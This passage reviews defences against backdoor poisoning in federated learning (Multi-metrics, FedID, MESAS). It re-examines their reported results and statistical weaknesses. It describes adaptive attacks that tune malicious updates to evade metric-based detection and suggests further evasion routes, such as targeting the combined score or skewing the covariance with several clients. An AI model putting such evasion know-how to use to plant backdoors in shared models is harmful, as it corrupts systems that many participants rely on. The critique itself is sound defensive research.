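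These theorems also may not apply well to client updates, because they mostly assume coordinates that vary independently. The parameters of a neural network change together in response to the same training examples, and the length of an update depends on the client's data and on how long it trained. In the example with five clients, the lengths ranged from 1.0 to 3.0, a relative contrast of 2, and the same contrast could occur in a network with a billion parameters. The effective dimension of data can also be much lower than the number of attributes. One of the databases that Mirkes and colleagues tested has 5,000 attributes but, by one of their estimates, an effective dimension of about 10. Euclidean length also clearly works as a defense against model replacement.

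If the theorem did apply, it would count against Manhattan length as much as against Euclidean length. The better reason for using both is that an attacker who sets one length to a chosen value has not set the other. This explanation fits the paper's ablation, in which Manhattan length alone did no better than Euclidean length alone against the stealthiest attack and helped only when combined with cosine similarity.

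## What the authors' own experiments on Multi-metrics showed

The experiments that Huang and colleagues published in 2023 support Multi-metrics more strongly than their theorem about Manhattan distance does. The team compared the method with plain federated averaging and six other defences. Most of the results come from two ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and the handwritten digits from EMNIST. The team also ran smaller tests on other photographs, loan records and tweets. For the two main datasets they set the Dirichlet parameter to 0.5, so clients held clearly different mixes of classes.

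### Two very different test conditions

The server selected ten clients per round in every test, but the number of attackers depended on the type of backdoor. A semantic backdoor reacts to naturally occurring inputs, without an added trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) used pixel triggers instead.

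| | Semantic backdoor | Trigger-based backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Model replacement, PGD, edge-case PGD | DBA |
| Clients in total | 200 | 100 |
| Attackers among the ten selected | One, in every tenth round | Four, in every round |
| Training rounds | 1,500 | 300 (CIFAR-10), 70 (EMNIST) |
| Local training passes, attacker and honest client | 5 and 2 | 6 and 2 (CIFAR-10), 10 and 1 (EMNIST) |

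In the semantic tests, only one update in a hundred was malicious. Three of the four attacks, including the one behind the paper's main result, therefore involved a single attacker who attacked infrequently. Only the DBA tests show how well the defence works against colluding attackers.

The attackers also trained for longer than the honest clients. In the semantic tests both used the same learning rate, so an attacker's model could move roughly 2.5 times as far from the global model before any scaling or projection. In the EMNIST trigger tests the attackers halved their learning rate but made ten times as many passes, so their models could move about five times as far. Longer training strengthens a backdoor but tends to make an update stand out. PGD corrects the update's Euclidean length afterwards but may leave other traces of the extra training. An attacker who trained as briefly as the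 honest clients might have been harder to find.

### Results against four attacks

The table gives backdoor accuracy and then main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10, both in percent. It includes two defences not described earlier. RFA replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Weak-DP shortens long updates and adds random noise without excluding any client.

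| Defence | Model replacement | DBA | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defence) | 64.80 / 86.95 | 90.44 / 79.23 | 14.44 / 87.04 | 55.10 / 87.14 |
| RFA | 25.56 / 86.69 | 57.69 / 79.60 | 52.56 / 87.10 | 65.31 / 86.47 |
| FoolsGold | 6.67 / 85.71 | 3.43 / 77.56 | 14.44 / 84.92 | 45.41 / 85.72 |
| Krum | 6.11 / 82.17 | 6.01 / 78.18 | 66.67 / 82.32 | 59.18 / 81.23 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.67 / 86.55 | 91.39 / 79.33 | 17.78 / 86.52 | 60.20 / 87.40 |
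| Weak-DP | 46.11 / 74.41 | 0.00 / 10.00 | 12.78 / 73.61 | 53.06 / 73.84 |
| FLAME | 0.56 / 80.58 | 37.24 / 76.78 | 0.56 / 81.24 | 5.12 / 81.41 |
| Multi-metrics | 0.56 / 86.34 | 9.98 / 79.61 | 0.56 / 86.44 | 3.06 / 86.86 |

Multi-metrics was the only defence in the table that kept backdoor accuracy below 10% under all four attacks without a clear loss of main-task accuracy. Against edge-case PGD, only Multi-metrics and FLAME worked, while the other defences left backdoor accuracy at 45% or more.

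Chance could easily explain the difference between the attacker's success rates of 3.06% against Multi-metrics and 5.12% against FLAME. Every edge-case result on CIFAR-10 except FLAME's corresponds to a whole number of images out of 196, which suggests a test set of that size. The attacker would then have succeeded on six images against Multi-metrics and about ten against FLAME. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied over repeated runs. Multi-metrics has a clearer advantage over FLAME in main-task accuracy, which was 5.45 percentage points higher on a test set of 10,000 images. Huang and colleagues attribute FLAME's lower accuracy to the noise it adds.

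The PGD column is weak evidence for any of the defences, because the attack hardly worked without one. Under FedAvg it reached a backdoor accuracy of 14.44%, far below the 60% at which Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful. This is probably because, except in the edge-case tests, Huang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled backdoor images, 10% of the total, and those clients' training worked against the backdoor. Model replacement overcame this by scaling up the malicious update, whereas PGD limits the update's length.

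Some defences even strengthened the PGD attack. Krum raised backdoor accuracy to 66.67%, because it uses a single update and sometimes chose the attacker's.

Multi-metrics did less well against DBA. Its backdoor accuracy of 9.98% was higher than FoolsGold's 3.43% and Krum's 6.01%, although those two lost one to two points of main-task accuracy compared with FedAvg. Some of the backdoor probably got through, since ordinary mistakes would explain only part of the 9.98%. The model misclassified about 20% of normal test images, and if those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2% of images would end up in the attacker's class.

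The DBA test was also unfavourable to some of the competitors. Krum's guarantee covers at most three malicious clients out of ten, and this test had four. Multi-Krum reached 91.39%. But the test suited FoolsGold, which was designed to counter groups of clients with a common goal. Weak-DP's backdoor accuracy of 0% is meaningless because its main-task accuracy was 10%, the same as a ten-class model gets by always giving the same answer.

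The EMNIST results are similar, but the edge-case result is more convincing. Under edge-case PGD, Multi-metrics reduced backdoor accuracy from 96% to 0%, compared with 12% for Krum and 13% for FLAME. All three kept main-task accuracy above 99%. Multi-metrics, Multi-Krum and FLAME all reached 0% backdoor accuracy against model replacement and PGD. Under DBA, Multi-metrics (4.23%) again did worse than Krum (0.56%) and FoolsGold (0.64%), and also worse than RFA (1.39%).

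On EMNIST, the model replacement attack reached a backdoor accuracy of 98% against FoolsGold. Huang and colleagues write that all the defences except RFA and Weak-DP stopped this attack, but that is true only of their CIFAR-10 results. FoolsGold's failure is consistent with its known weakness against a lone attacker, but that weakness does not always let the attack succeed, since backdoor accuracy against FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 was only 6.67%.

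### The ranking score

Huang and colleagues combine all these results into a ranking score. For each attack, they take the relative change in main-task accuracy compared with FedAvg and subtract the relative change in backdoor accuracy. They then add up the results for the four attacks. Multi-metrics scored 3.77 on CIFAR-10, ahead of FLAME with 3.21. On EMNIST it scored 3.95, and Krum came second with 3.76.

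On their project page, Huang and colleagues describe the method as almost 400% better than the baseline. That figure adds up the improvements against four attacks. A defence that eliminated every backdoor and left main-task accuracy unchanged would score 4, so the method's score of 3.77 is an average improvement of 94% per attack.

The score also gives the most weight to failures against the weakest attack. A defence can gain at most 1 point per attack by lowering backdoor accuracy, but it can lose many more when backdoor accuracy under FedAvg is low. On EMNIST, PGD reached only 10% backdoor accuracy under FedAvg but 94% under FoolsGold. This lowered FoolsGold's score by 8.4 points, bringing its total to −7.49. Model replacement reached 98% under FoolsGold, but this barely lowered the score because the attack had already reached 96% under FedAvg.

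### Loans, tweets and a larger image dataset

Huang and colleagues also compared Multi-metrics with FedAvg on three more datasets. CINIC10 is an image collection 4.5 times the size of CIFAR-10. LOAN contains Lending Club financial records, with the status of each loan as the class to predict. Sentiment140 contains tweets labelled by sentiment.

| Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, FedAvg | Backdoor accuracy, Multi-metrics | Main-task accuracy, FedAvg | Main-task accuracy, Multi-metrics |
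|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC10 | 36.22% | 4.59% | 80.02% | 76.24% |
| LOAN | 61.36% | 0% | 89.05% | 88.52% |
| Sentiment140 | 89.17% | 5.83% | 82.59% | 81.67% |

Multi-metrics evidently works on more than image models, since the loan test used a small network of three fully connected layers and the tweet test used a recurrent network. Main-task accuracy fell more on CINIC10, by 3.8 points. The comparison includes no other defence, so it doesn't show whether Krum or FLAME would have done as well.

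The loan test could have been especially informative because loan data divide naturally by US state. Huang and colleagues say they treated each state as one client, but their list of settings gives 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9 for this dataset, which describes an artificial split. It is therefore unclear whether they tested Multi-metrics on any naturally divided data.

On CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, they varied the Dirichlet parameter between 0.2 and 1.0 under edge-case PGD. Backdoor accuracy stayed low throughout, and main-task accuracy fell slightly at 0.2. This is good evidence that Multi-metrics works on moderately uneven data. However, they did not test the extreme case that Ye and colleagues describe, in which each client has a single class, and they drew every client's mix of classes from the same distribution.

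### Which parts of the method matter

Huang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the defence and repeated three of the CIFAR-10 attacks. The table shows backdoor accuracy in percent.

| Version | Model replacement | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.80 | 14.44 | 55.10 |
| Manhattan length only | 0.56 | 25.56 | 64.80 |
| Euclidean length only | 0.56 | 17.78 | 54.08 |
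| Cosine similarity only | 2.22 | 30.00 | 66.84 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 1.11 | 28.63 | 67.35 |
| Euclidean and cosine | 0.56 | 16.11 | 63.78 |
| Manhattan and cosine | 1.67 | 23.68 | 6.63 |
| All three | 0.56 | 0.56 | 3.06 |
| All three, maximum normalisation instead of whitening | 0.56 | 25.56 | 62.24 |
| All three, deviation from the mean instead of difference sums | 0.56 | 1.67 | 7.14 |

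Any single metric was enough to defend against model replacement, because the scaled-up update stands out. Against edge-case PGD, no single metric did noticeably better than no defence. Manhattan length and cosine similarity together reduced backdoor accuracy to 6.63%, and adding Euclidean length reduced it to 3.06%, a difference of seven images out of 196.

Against ordinary PGD, every version with one or two metrics did worse than FedAvg. An attacker who gets past the filter has a larger share of the average, so a filter that often misses the attacker can be worse than having no filter.

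Euclidean length never contributed most to the score under PGD, but leaving it out raised backdoor accuracy from 0.56% to 23.68%. Whitening may explain this, because an ordinary Euclidean length can make an unusual Manhattan length stand out.

That explanation is incomplete, because the two lengths failed against edge-case PGD when used without cosine similarity. Their backdoor accuracy of 67.35% was the worst of any combination. Cosine similarity must have added something essential, but the experiments don't show what. Manhattan length never contributed most under model replacement, but it was redundant there rather than useless, since it stopped that attack on its own.

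In the ablation of whitening, maximum normalisation uses all three metrics, yet some of its results are identical to those of Manhattan length alone. The two rows have the same backdoor and main-task accuracies under model replacement (0.56% and 83.86%) and under PGD (25.56% and 83.74%). Two separately trained models are very unlikely to agree to two decimals on both measures, let alone under two attacks, so the simplest explanation is a copying error. That would leave only the edge-case attack as evidence for whitening, though the difference there is very large, with a backdoor accuracy of 62.24% under maximum normalisation and 3.06% under whitening.

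The choice of difference sums matters less. When Huang and colleagues measured each client's deviation from the mean instead, backdoor accuracy under edge-case PGD was 7.14%. They write that even this version beat the previous state of the art by almost 40%, but that comparison leaves out FLAME, which had a lower backdoor accuracy of 5.12%.

### How many clients to keep

Huang and colleagues varied $p$, the fraction of clients that the server keeps, from 0.1 to 0.9 under edge-case PGD. The best value was 0.3, and backdoor accuracy stayed low from 0.1 to 0.7. They conclude that the defence does not depend heavily on tuning $p$. They do not state which value they used for their main results.

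Each attacked round in these tests contained one malicious client. If that client had always received the highest score, the server would have excluded it even at $p = 0.9$, where it drops one client out of ten. It drops two at $p = 0.8$ and three at $p = 0.7$. The defence was reliable only up to $p = 0.7$, which suggests that the attacker usually had one of the three highest scores but not consistently one of the top two, and that one or two honest clients often scored higher.

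Values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7 are safe only when there is a single attacker. At $p = 0.7$, the server could not exclude all four attackers in a DBA round.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues varied the share of attackers among all clients from 10% to 60%. Every defence failed at 50%. If the server draws ten clients at random from a population that is half attackers, the attackers outnumber the honest clients in about 38% of rounds and equal them in another 25%. Huang and colleagues describe their method as invariant to the number of attackers, but their results support this only below 50%.

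With Multi-metrics, backdoor accuracy under the edge-case PGD attack stayed low whether the attacker took part in every round or only one round in ten.

### Honest clients and running cost

Huang and colleagues report only backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy, and give no true or false positive rates.

The false positive rate depends almost entirely on $p$. In the semantic tests, nine rounds in ten contained no attacker, so at $p = 0.3$ the rate would be about 70% even if the server caught the attacker every time.

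Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 under edge-case PGD was only slightly lower with Multi-metrics (86.86%) than with FedAvg (87.14%). With 200 clients and only ten classes, the server probably kept other clients whose data resembled those of the clients it rejected. Huang and colleagues interpret the higher main-task accuracy with whitening as a sign that the defence can distinguish unusual honest clients from malicious ones. They may be right, but accuracy for each class, or a count of how often the server rejected each client, would have tested this properly. Training converged slightly more slowly with Multi-metrics than with FedAvg.

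Multi-metrics takes fairly little time to run. Huang and colleagues measured 24.62 seconds for FedAvg and 30.19 for Multi-metrics, an increase of 23%. FoolsGold took 78.67 seconds. Krum compares every pair of updates but took only 25.98 seconds, because ten clients make just 45 pairs. Adding a fourth metric, which they do not name, increased the time for Multi-metrics to 33.74 seconds.

### FedID, the 2025 extension

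*FedID* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the defence. It keeps the three metrics and the whitening but selects clients with a modified z-score, and the new experiments include an attacker who tries to evade the defence. 李 (2026) explains the new rule and the tests in more detail in *面向联邦学习的后门攻击检测与防御*, a seminar talk at the Beijing Institute of Technology on detecting backdoors in federated learning.

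An ordinary z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. Both quantities are sensitive to outliers, so a few attackers with extreme scores can distort them. FedID replaces the mean with the lowest score in the round and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\delta_i - \min_j \delta_j}{\mathrm{MAD}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K)}$$

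The server keeps the clients with $\gamma_i < 1$, so the operator no longer has to choose $p$, and the number of clients kept can change from round to round. 李 explains the change by noting that the defender does not know how many attackers a round contains.

The rule can never keep more than half of the clients. The scores below the median, together with the one or two middle scores, make up more than half of the total, and none of them is farther from the median than the lowest score is. The MAD is therefore at most the gap between the lowest score and the median, so the cut-off, which is the lowest score plus the MAD, cannot lie above the median.

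The four example scores in the 2023 paper's overview figure, 10.5, 11.9, 13.2 and 39.7, show how strict the cut-off can be. Their median is 12.55 and their MAD is 1.35, so the cut-off is 11.85. The server would keep only the client at 10.5 and exclude the clients at 11.9 and 13.2 along with the obvious outlier at 39.7.

With ten clients and no attacker, FedID rejects at least five honest clients, a false positive rate of 50% or more. With one attacker, it rejects at least four of the nine honest clients. The rule is equivalent to setting $p$ to at most 0.5 in each round, which is within the range that worked against edge-case PGD in 2023. It also excludes every attacker whose score is above the median, even if there are four of them. FedID therefore removes the need to guess the number of attackers, but it still rejects honest clients because it always excludes at least half of all clients.

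The tests again use model replacement, DBA, PGD and edge-case PGD. They add Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and another defence for comparison, FLPruning. According to 李, FedID had the highest ranking score on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. FLAME also withstood edge-case PGD, but again lost main-task accuracy. All the defences performed clearly worse when more than half of the clients were malicious. FedID accounted for 9.11% of the total computation, compared with about 18% for the defence in the 2023 measurements. The evaluation still relies on backdoor and main-task accuracy.

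The most important addition is the adaptive attacker, which the 2023 threat model allowed but the experiments did not include. This attacker knows how FedID works and trains the malicious model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\beta)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{Man}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Euc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cos}})$$

The first term rewards correct classification on the attacker's data, including the backdoor. The other three penalise abnormal values on each metric. A small $\beta$ makes the update inconspicuous but limits how well the model learns the backdoor, while a large $\beta$ does the opposite.

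Once $\beta$ exceeded 0.3, backdoor accuracy under FedAvg rose quickly, so the attack could succeed when there was no defence. Under FedID, backdoor accuracy stayed close to zero, most clearly on EMNIST, and the defence still worked at $\beta = 0.5$. This supports the idea that attackers have difficulty hiding on three metrics at once. But other groups have since reported much poorer results for Multi-metrics in their own tests.

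The attack could also be made stronger. If the three penalties enter the loss without rescaling, as the formula suggests, the Manhattan term can be more than a thousand times larger than the others and dominate the optimisation. The loss penalises each metric separately, whereas FedID scores the combination. An attacker could aim directly for a low $\delta$, for example by imitating the usual relation between the two lengths, or use several clients to change the covariance matrix from which the server computes the scores.

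## MESAS: six metrics tested one after another

In MESAS (short for Metric-Cascades), which Krauß and Dmitrienko published in 2023, the server computes six metrics, tests them one after another and can exclude a client for standing out on just one. Multi-metrics and FedID instead merge three metrics into a single score, so a client's value on one metric affects how much its value on another counts. The number of clients MESAS excludes varies from round to round, so the operator does not have to choose a fraction to keep. In principle, MESAS need not exclude any honest client in a round without an attack.

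### What the six metrics measure

Each metric compares the model $w_i$ that a client returns with the global model $w_0$ that the server sent out. In the table, $\Delta_j$ is the change in parameter $j$, $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $d$ is the number of parameters.

| Metric | Definition | Manipulation it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | $1-\frac{w_0\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_0\rVert_2\lVert w_i\rVert_2}$ | Training that turns the model in an unusual direction |
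| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$ | Scaling up the update |
| Count | Number of parameters with $\Delta_j>0$ | Reversing the signs of the update |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^2$ | Changes that are unusually uneven across the parameters |
| Minimum | Smallest change in any parameter | Unusual treatment of single parameters |
| Maximum | Largest change in any parameter | A backdoor concentrated in a few parameters |

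The count is the most unusual of the six. It ignores how far each parameter moved and records only how many went up. An invented model with four parameters shows how it complements the Euclidean distance and the maximum:

| Update | Euclidean distance | Count | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Scaled up: (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Signs flipped: (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
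| Concentrated: (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Flipping the signs changes the count but not the Euclidean distance or the maximum. The concentrated update also has an ordinary Euclidean distance, but its maximum and count stand out. In a real network, the count is a weaker signal of sign flipping if about half of the parameters normally go up, because about half still go up after the flip.

The server computes each metric for the whole model and for every layer, because a change in a small layer can be hard to detect in a metric computed over a large network. Suppose the last layer normally accounts for 5% of an update's squared length, and an attacker doubles the length of the change in that layer. The squared length of the whole update then rises by 15% and its length by only 7%, which is easy to miss among clients with different data. The Euclidean distance for the last layer alone,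 however, is twice its normal value.

Krauß and Dmitrienko ran their main tests on ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers of weights. Computing six metrics for each layer and for the whole model gives 114 values per client, or more if the software treats biases and normalisation parameters as separate layers.

### The pruning loop

For each metric, the server takes the values of all clients still in the round and splits them at the median. If honest values scatter evenly around the median, the two halves should mirror each other. Malicious clients with similar unusual values land in the same half and break the symmetry.

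Three statistical tests compare the halves. The t-test compares their means, Levene's test compares their spread, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between their distributions. A fourth check, the three-sigma rule, flags single values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

If a test is significant, the server clusters the clients' values into two groups and drops the smaller one, assuming that most clients are honest. It repeats this process on the remaining clients until no test is significant.

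To be informative, the comparison has to use each value's distance from the median, because the raw values are always higher in the upper half. For example, 11 of 20 clients might be honest, with Euclidean distances of 0.90, 0.92 and so on up to 1.10, while the nine malicious clients all have 1.50. The median is 1.09. The lower half contains ten honest clients, whose average distance from the median is 0.10. The upper half contains one honest client and all nine malicious ones, with an average distance of 0.37. The t-test gives a p-value far below 0.0001, so chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference. Clustering separates the 11 honest clients from the nine malicious ones, and the server drops the nine. The remaining values are symmetrical around their median of 1.00, so the loop stops for this metric.

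The loop can catch attackers that a single pass would miss. A group of extreme attackers can widen the spread of scores so much that a second, subtler group looks normal. Once the server has dropped the first group, the second may stand out.

### A lone attacker is harder to see than nine

The tests that compare two halves work best when there are many attackers. With a single attacker, one half contains one extreme value among ordinary ones. That value raises the half's average, but it also raises the variance in the t-test's denominator, so beyond some point a more extreme value no longer makes the attacker easier to detect.

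The next table gives the p-value of each test and how many standard deviations an attacker's value is from the mean. The figures are for a case in which the server compares distances from the median, the honest clients have almost identical values, and all the attackers share one value very far from the honest ones.

| Attackers | t-test | Levene's test | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Standard deviations from the mean |
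|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.33 | 0.04 | about 1 | 4.25 |
| 9 of 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 1.08 |

With nine attackers out of 20, which is the setting Krauß and Dmitrienko used, the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test both give a very clear signal. With one attacker out of 20, those two tests are useless but the three-sigma rule works. With one attacker out of ten, the three-sigma rule cannot work either, because no value in a sample of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. Only Levene's test would raise an alarm, and only at a significance level of 5%. (The figures are for the original form of the test. A common variant, which measures spread around the median, gives 0.35 for the lone attacker in ten.)

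One attacker among ten clients is a common test setting. MESAS could still catch such an attacker by accident, if an asymmetry among the honest clients triggers a test and the clustering then isolates the attacker, but this will not happen in every round.

### Hundreds of tests on about 20 clients

A significance level is the false-alarm rate a tester accepts when there is nothing to find. Researchers usually choose 5% or 1%. Either is reasonable for a single test, but MESAS runs three significance tests on each of 114 sets of values, for a total of 342 tests in one pass over ResNet-18.

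At a significance level of 1%, 342 tests produce 3.4 false alarms on average, and at 5% they produce 17. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% level would be 97%. They are far from independent, because an update that is long in one layer tends to be long in others. This dependence doesn't change the average, but it makes the false alarms cluster, so some rounds have none.

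These figures also rely on the assumption that honest values are distributed symmetrically, which non-IID data can easily violate. If seven of 20 honest clients hold mainly pictures of animals and the other 13 mainly pictures of vehicles, their updates may form two groups in the last layer. The tests would then detect a real difference between the halves, and the server would drop seven honest clients.

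The standard remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, but this would make MESAS much less sensitive. Dividing a level of 1% by 342 gives a threshold of about 0.003%. Even with nine extreme attackers among 20 clients, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has a p-value of 0.02%, which is above that threshold. The t-test could still detect these attackers, but it too would miss a subtler attack.

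A false alarm can also do more damage than the loss of a few honest clients, because the server assumes after each step that the larger group is honest. Suppose a round starts with 11 honest clients and nine attackers. If a false alarm removes three honest clients, the attackers outnumber the remaining eight, and the server drops the honest group the next time the clustering separates the two sides. With nine attackers out of 20 clients, the order in which the server tests the metrics can therefore decide the outcome. Krauß and Dmitrienko's good results suggest that this reversal was rare in their tests.

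### The strong adaptive attacker

Many earlier defences were tested against attackers who adapted to one metric. In the constrain-and-scale attack, for instance, the attacker chooses the form of the penalty on unusual updates. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that this is too weak a test. Their strong adaptive attacker knows which metrics the server uses and adapts to several of them at once, while still trying to plant the backdoor and preserve main-task accuracy. They report that such an attacker can easily get past the existing defences they tested.

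An attacker has to meet many more conditions to evade MESAS, because the malicious model must look ordinary on six metrics, both as a whole and in each layer. The defence's central claim is that these conditions conflict, so making the model look ordinary on one metric makes it stand out on another.

Arithmetic supports part of this claim. The Euclidean distance and the variance are linked by

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 = d\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)+\bar\Delta^2\big)$$

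so an attacker who shifts all parameters in the same direction and then restores the normal Euclidean distance ends up with a variance that is too low. The maximum limits the attacker in a different way. If no parameter changes by more than $M$, an update of Euclidean length $L$ has to change at least $L^2/M^2$ parameters. With $L=1$ and $M=0.01$, that is 10,000 parameters. An attacker who planned to put the backdoor into a few hundred parameters must either exceed the usual maximum or spread the change, and a wider change is more likely to interfere with the main task or to affect the count.

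The layers also constrain the attacker, because the squared lengths of their updates add up to the squared length of the whole update. If an attacker makes a larger change than usual in one layer and shrinks the changes in the others to keep the total length normal, several layers have unusual values instead of one.

But these links still leave an attacker many possible updates. Shuffling the changes in an honest update among the parameters within each layer preserves the Euclidean distance, count, variance, minimum and maximum, both for every layer and for the whole model. Only the cosine distance can change. A randomly shuffled update is useless to an attacker, but the example shows that very different updates can share five of the six metrics. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, far too many for 114 values to determine.

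So it's an open question whether an effective backdoor fits into the remaining space. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested this by trying to build attackers that satisfied all the conditions at once, and MESAS still detected them. This doesn't prove that no such attacker exists. The attempts may have failed because the aims conflict, or because the method for balancing them was not good enough, and the second possibility becomes more important as attack methods improve. In 2024, Krauß, König and colleagues reported in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* that an automated form of adaptation challenges defences that rely on multiple metrics.

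### The authors' own tests

Krauß and Dmitrienko evaluated MESAS with nine backdoors and three datasets. In their default setting, 20 clients train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Nine of the clients are malicious, which is the most that leaves an honest majority.

| Setting | Backdoor accuracy without a defence | Backdoor accuracy with MESAS |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 42.94% | 1.85% |
| Strongly differing client data | 77.37% | 2.37% |

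The second row is the more impressive result, because honest clients with very different data should be harder to tell from attackers, and the attack was much stronger there. In the default setting, the undefended attack did not reach the paper's 60% threshold for success, so the reduction to 1.85% is weaker evidence for the defense than it seems.

The setting also favours MESAS, because having nine attackers is close to ideal for tests that compare two halves of the clients, though it is a severe challenge for any defence that needs an honest majority. A round with one or two attackers might be harder for MESAS, even though it would look easier.

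MESAS also did well against three untargeted attacks, with detection accuracies of 95%, 100% and 100%. Detection accuracy is the share of all clients, honest and malicious, that the defence classifies correctly. In one round with 20 clients, 95% means one mistake. Missing one of the nine attackers would make the true positive rate 89%, while flagging one of the 11 honest clients would make the false positive rate 9%.

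The exception was a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters training images but leaves their labels correct, hoping that the model will associate the alteration with the class. MESAS accepted 81% of the malicious updates (its false negative rate), probably because training on correctly labelled images differs too little from honest training for the six metrics to be of much use. This kind of attack may also be too weak to plant a working backdoor, in which case missing it does no harm. Checking this would require measuring the resulting model's backdoor accuracy, ideally after many rounds.

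MESAS added an average of 24.37 seconds per round, which Krauß and Dmitrienko consider small. Over 1,000 rounds, that would come to almost seven hours. Huang and colleagues measured an overhead of less than six seconds for Multi-metrics, but they used different hardware and half as many clients per round, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

### A test in which MESAS failed almost completely

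Two other groups have since used MESAS as a baseline for their own defences. Both had an interest in MESAS performing worse than their method, and their results differed greatly.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanDam*, tested MESAS against attackers who persist for hundreds of rounds. In their own defence, the server trains the global model on unrelated images with random labels before each round, which leaves less unused capacity for a backdoor. It does not try to detect attackers. For the comparison they simulated 100 clients and selected ten per round, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, so the clients' data differed only mildly. The attack began in round 430, when main-task accuracy was about 78%, and in most of the CIFAR-10 tests a single attacker then took part in 600 consecutive rounds.

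The experiments combined three ways of training the malicious model with four kinds of backdoor. Neurotoxin mainly changes parameters that honest clients rarely change, and Chameleon is designed to make the backdoor last. A blended backdoor mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. TaCT (targeted contamination attack) responds to the trigger only on images from one chosen class. Each table cell gives the backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, first without a defence and then with MESAS.

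| Backdoor | PGD | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 78.73 / 77.65 | 79.49 / 80.38 | 78.91 / 80.61 |
| Semantic | 65.32 / 79.67 | 64.42 / 89.41 | 63.32 / 83.27 |
| Edge-case | 70.39 / 70.46 | 67.27 / 61.23 | 51.66 / 59.95 |
| TaCT | 96.34 / 92.67 | 95.11 / 86.60 | 97.35 / 94.50 |

MESAS worsened the results in seven of the 12 cases, and its largest improvement was 8.5 points. It did no better against two attacks that optimise the trigger together with the model. Under one of these attacks, PFedBA, backdoor accuracy reached 99.73% after 100 rounds.

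The defence helped the semantic backdoors most, raising their success by 14 to 25 points. A filter that drops honest clients and keeps the attacker typically produces such an increase. The comparison may be slightly unfair, however, because Dai and colleagues' undefended baseline still shortened long updates.

They also varied the attacker's learning rate, which controls how far the malicious model moves. A higher rate should make the update easier to detect. But with MESAS, backdoor accuracy rose from 65.41% at a rate of 0.01 to 83.64% at 0.04, almost exactly as it did without a defence. With FLAME, it fell from 83.16% to 12.26% over the same range. The MESAS result is consistent with the calculation for one attacker among ten clients, in which even an extremely unusual update may not trigger any of the tests. Dai and colleagues do not report how many attackers MESAS caught, so we cannot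 confirm that this was the reason.

The results on more uneven data suggest that honest clients were wrongly rejected. The next table shows the tests with a blended backdoor, Neurotoxin and a learning rate of 0.025.

| Dirichlet parameter | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, MESAS | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 79.49% | 80.38% | 90.43% | 88.10% |
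| 0.5 | 82.24% | 82.66% | 89.46% | 88.81% |
| 0.2 | 66.13% | 80.41% | 88.09% | 82.87% |

At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, MESAS lowered main-task accuracy by more than five points and raised backdoor accuracy by 14 points. One would expect both changes if the server dropped many honest clients with unusual data and kept the attacker. The main-task figures should be read with some caution, because another table in the paper, which seems to describe the same test as the first row, gives 90.02% for MESAS instead of 88.10%. A two-point discrepancy could explain the difference in main-task accuracy at 0.9 but not the one at 0.2.

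The use of a lone attacker cannot fully explain the failures, because Dai and colleagues also tested groups of attackers. Their tests with the largest groups came close to the conditions under which Krauß and Dmitrienko reported success.

| Attack | Malicious clients per round | No defence | MESAS | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 20% | 87.05% | 82.42% | 10.66% |
| Neurotoxin | 30% | 87.77% | 88.81% | 10.92% |
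| Neurotoxin | 40% | 89.03% | 79.76% | 13.10% |
| DBA | 40% | 96.84% | 89.20% | 10.38% |

The t-test should detect four attackers who share an extreme value, even among ten clients, so these attackers probably did not have extreme values on the six metrics. FoolsGold, which checks for updates that resemble each other, kept backdoor accuracy at 10–13% in all four tests. The six metrics in MESAS, like the three in Multi-metrics, do not directly compare clients' updates with each other.

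The length of the attack also matters. FreqFed, another defence in the comparison, at first caught more than 90% of the malicious DBA updates, yet backdoor accuracy still rose to about 40% by round 600. As the backdoor became part of the global model, the malicious updates increasingly resembled those from honest clients. Detection then fell below 80%, and backdoor accuracy passed 90%. The same process could make MESAS fail over 600 rounds even if its detection rate in a single round is respectable.

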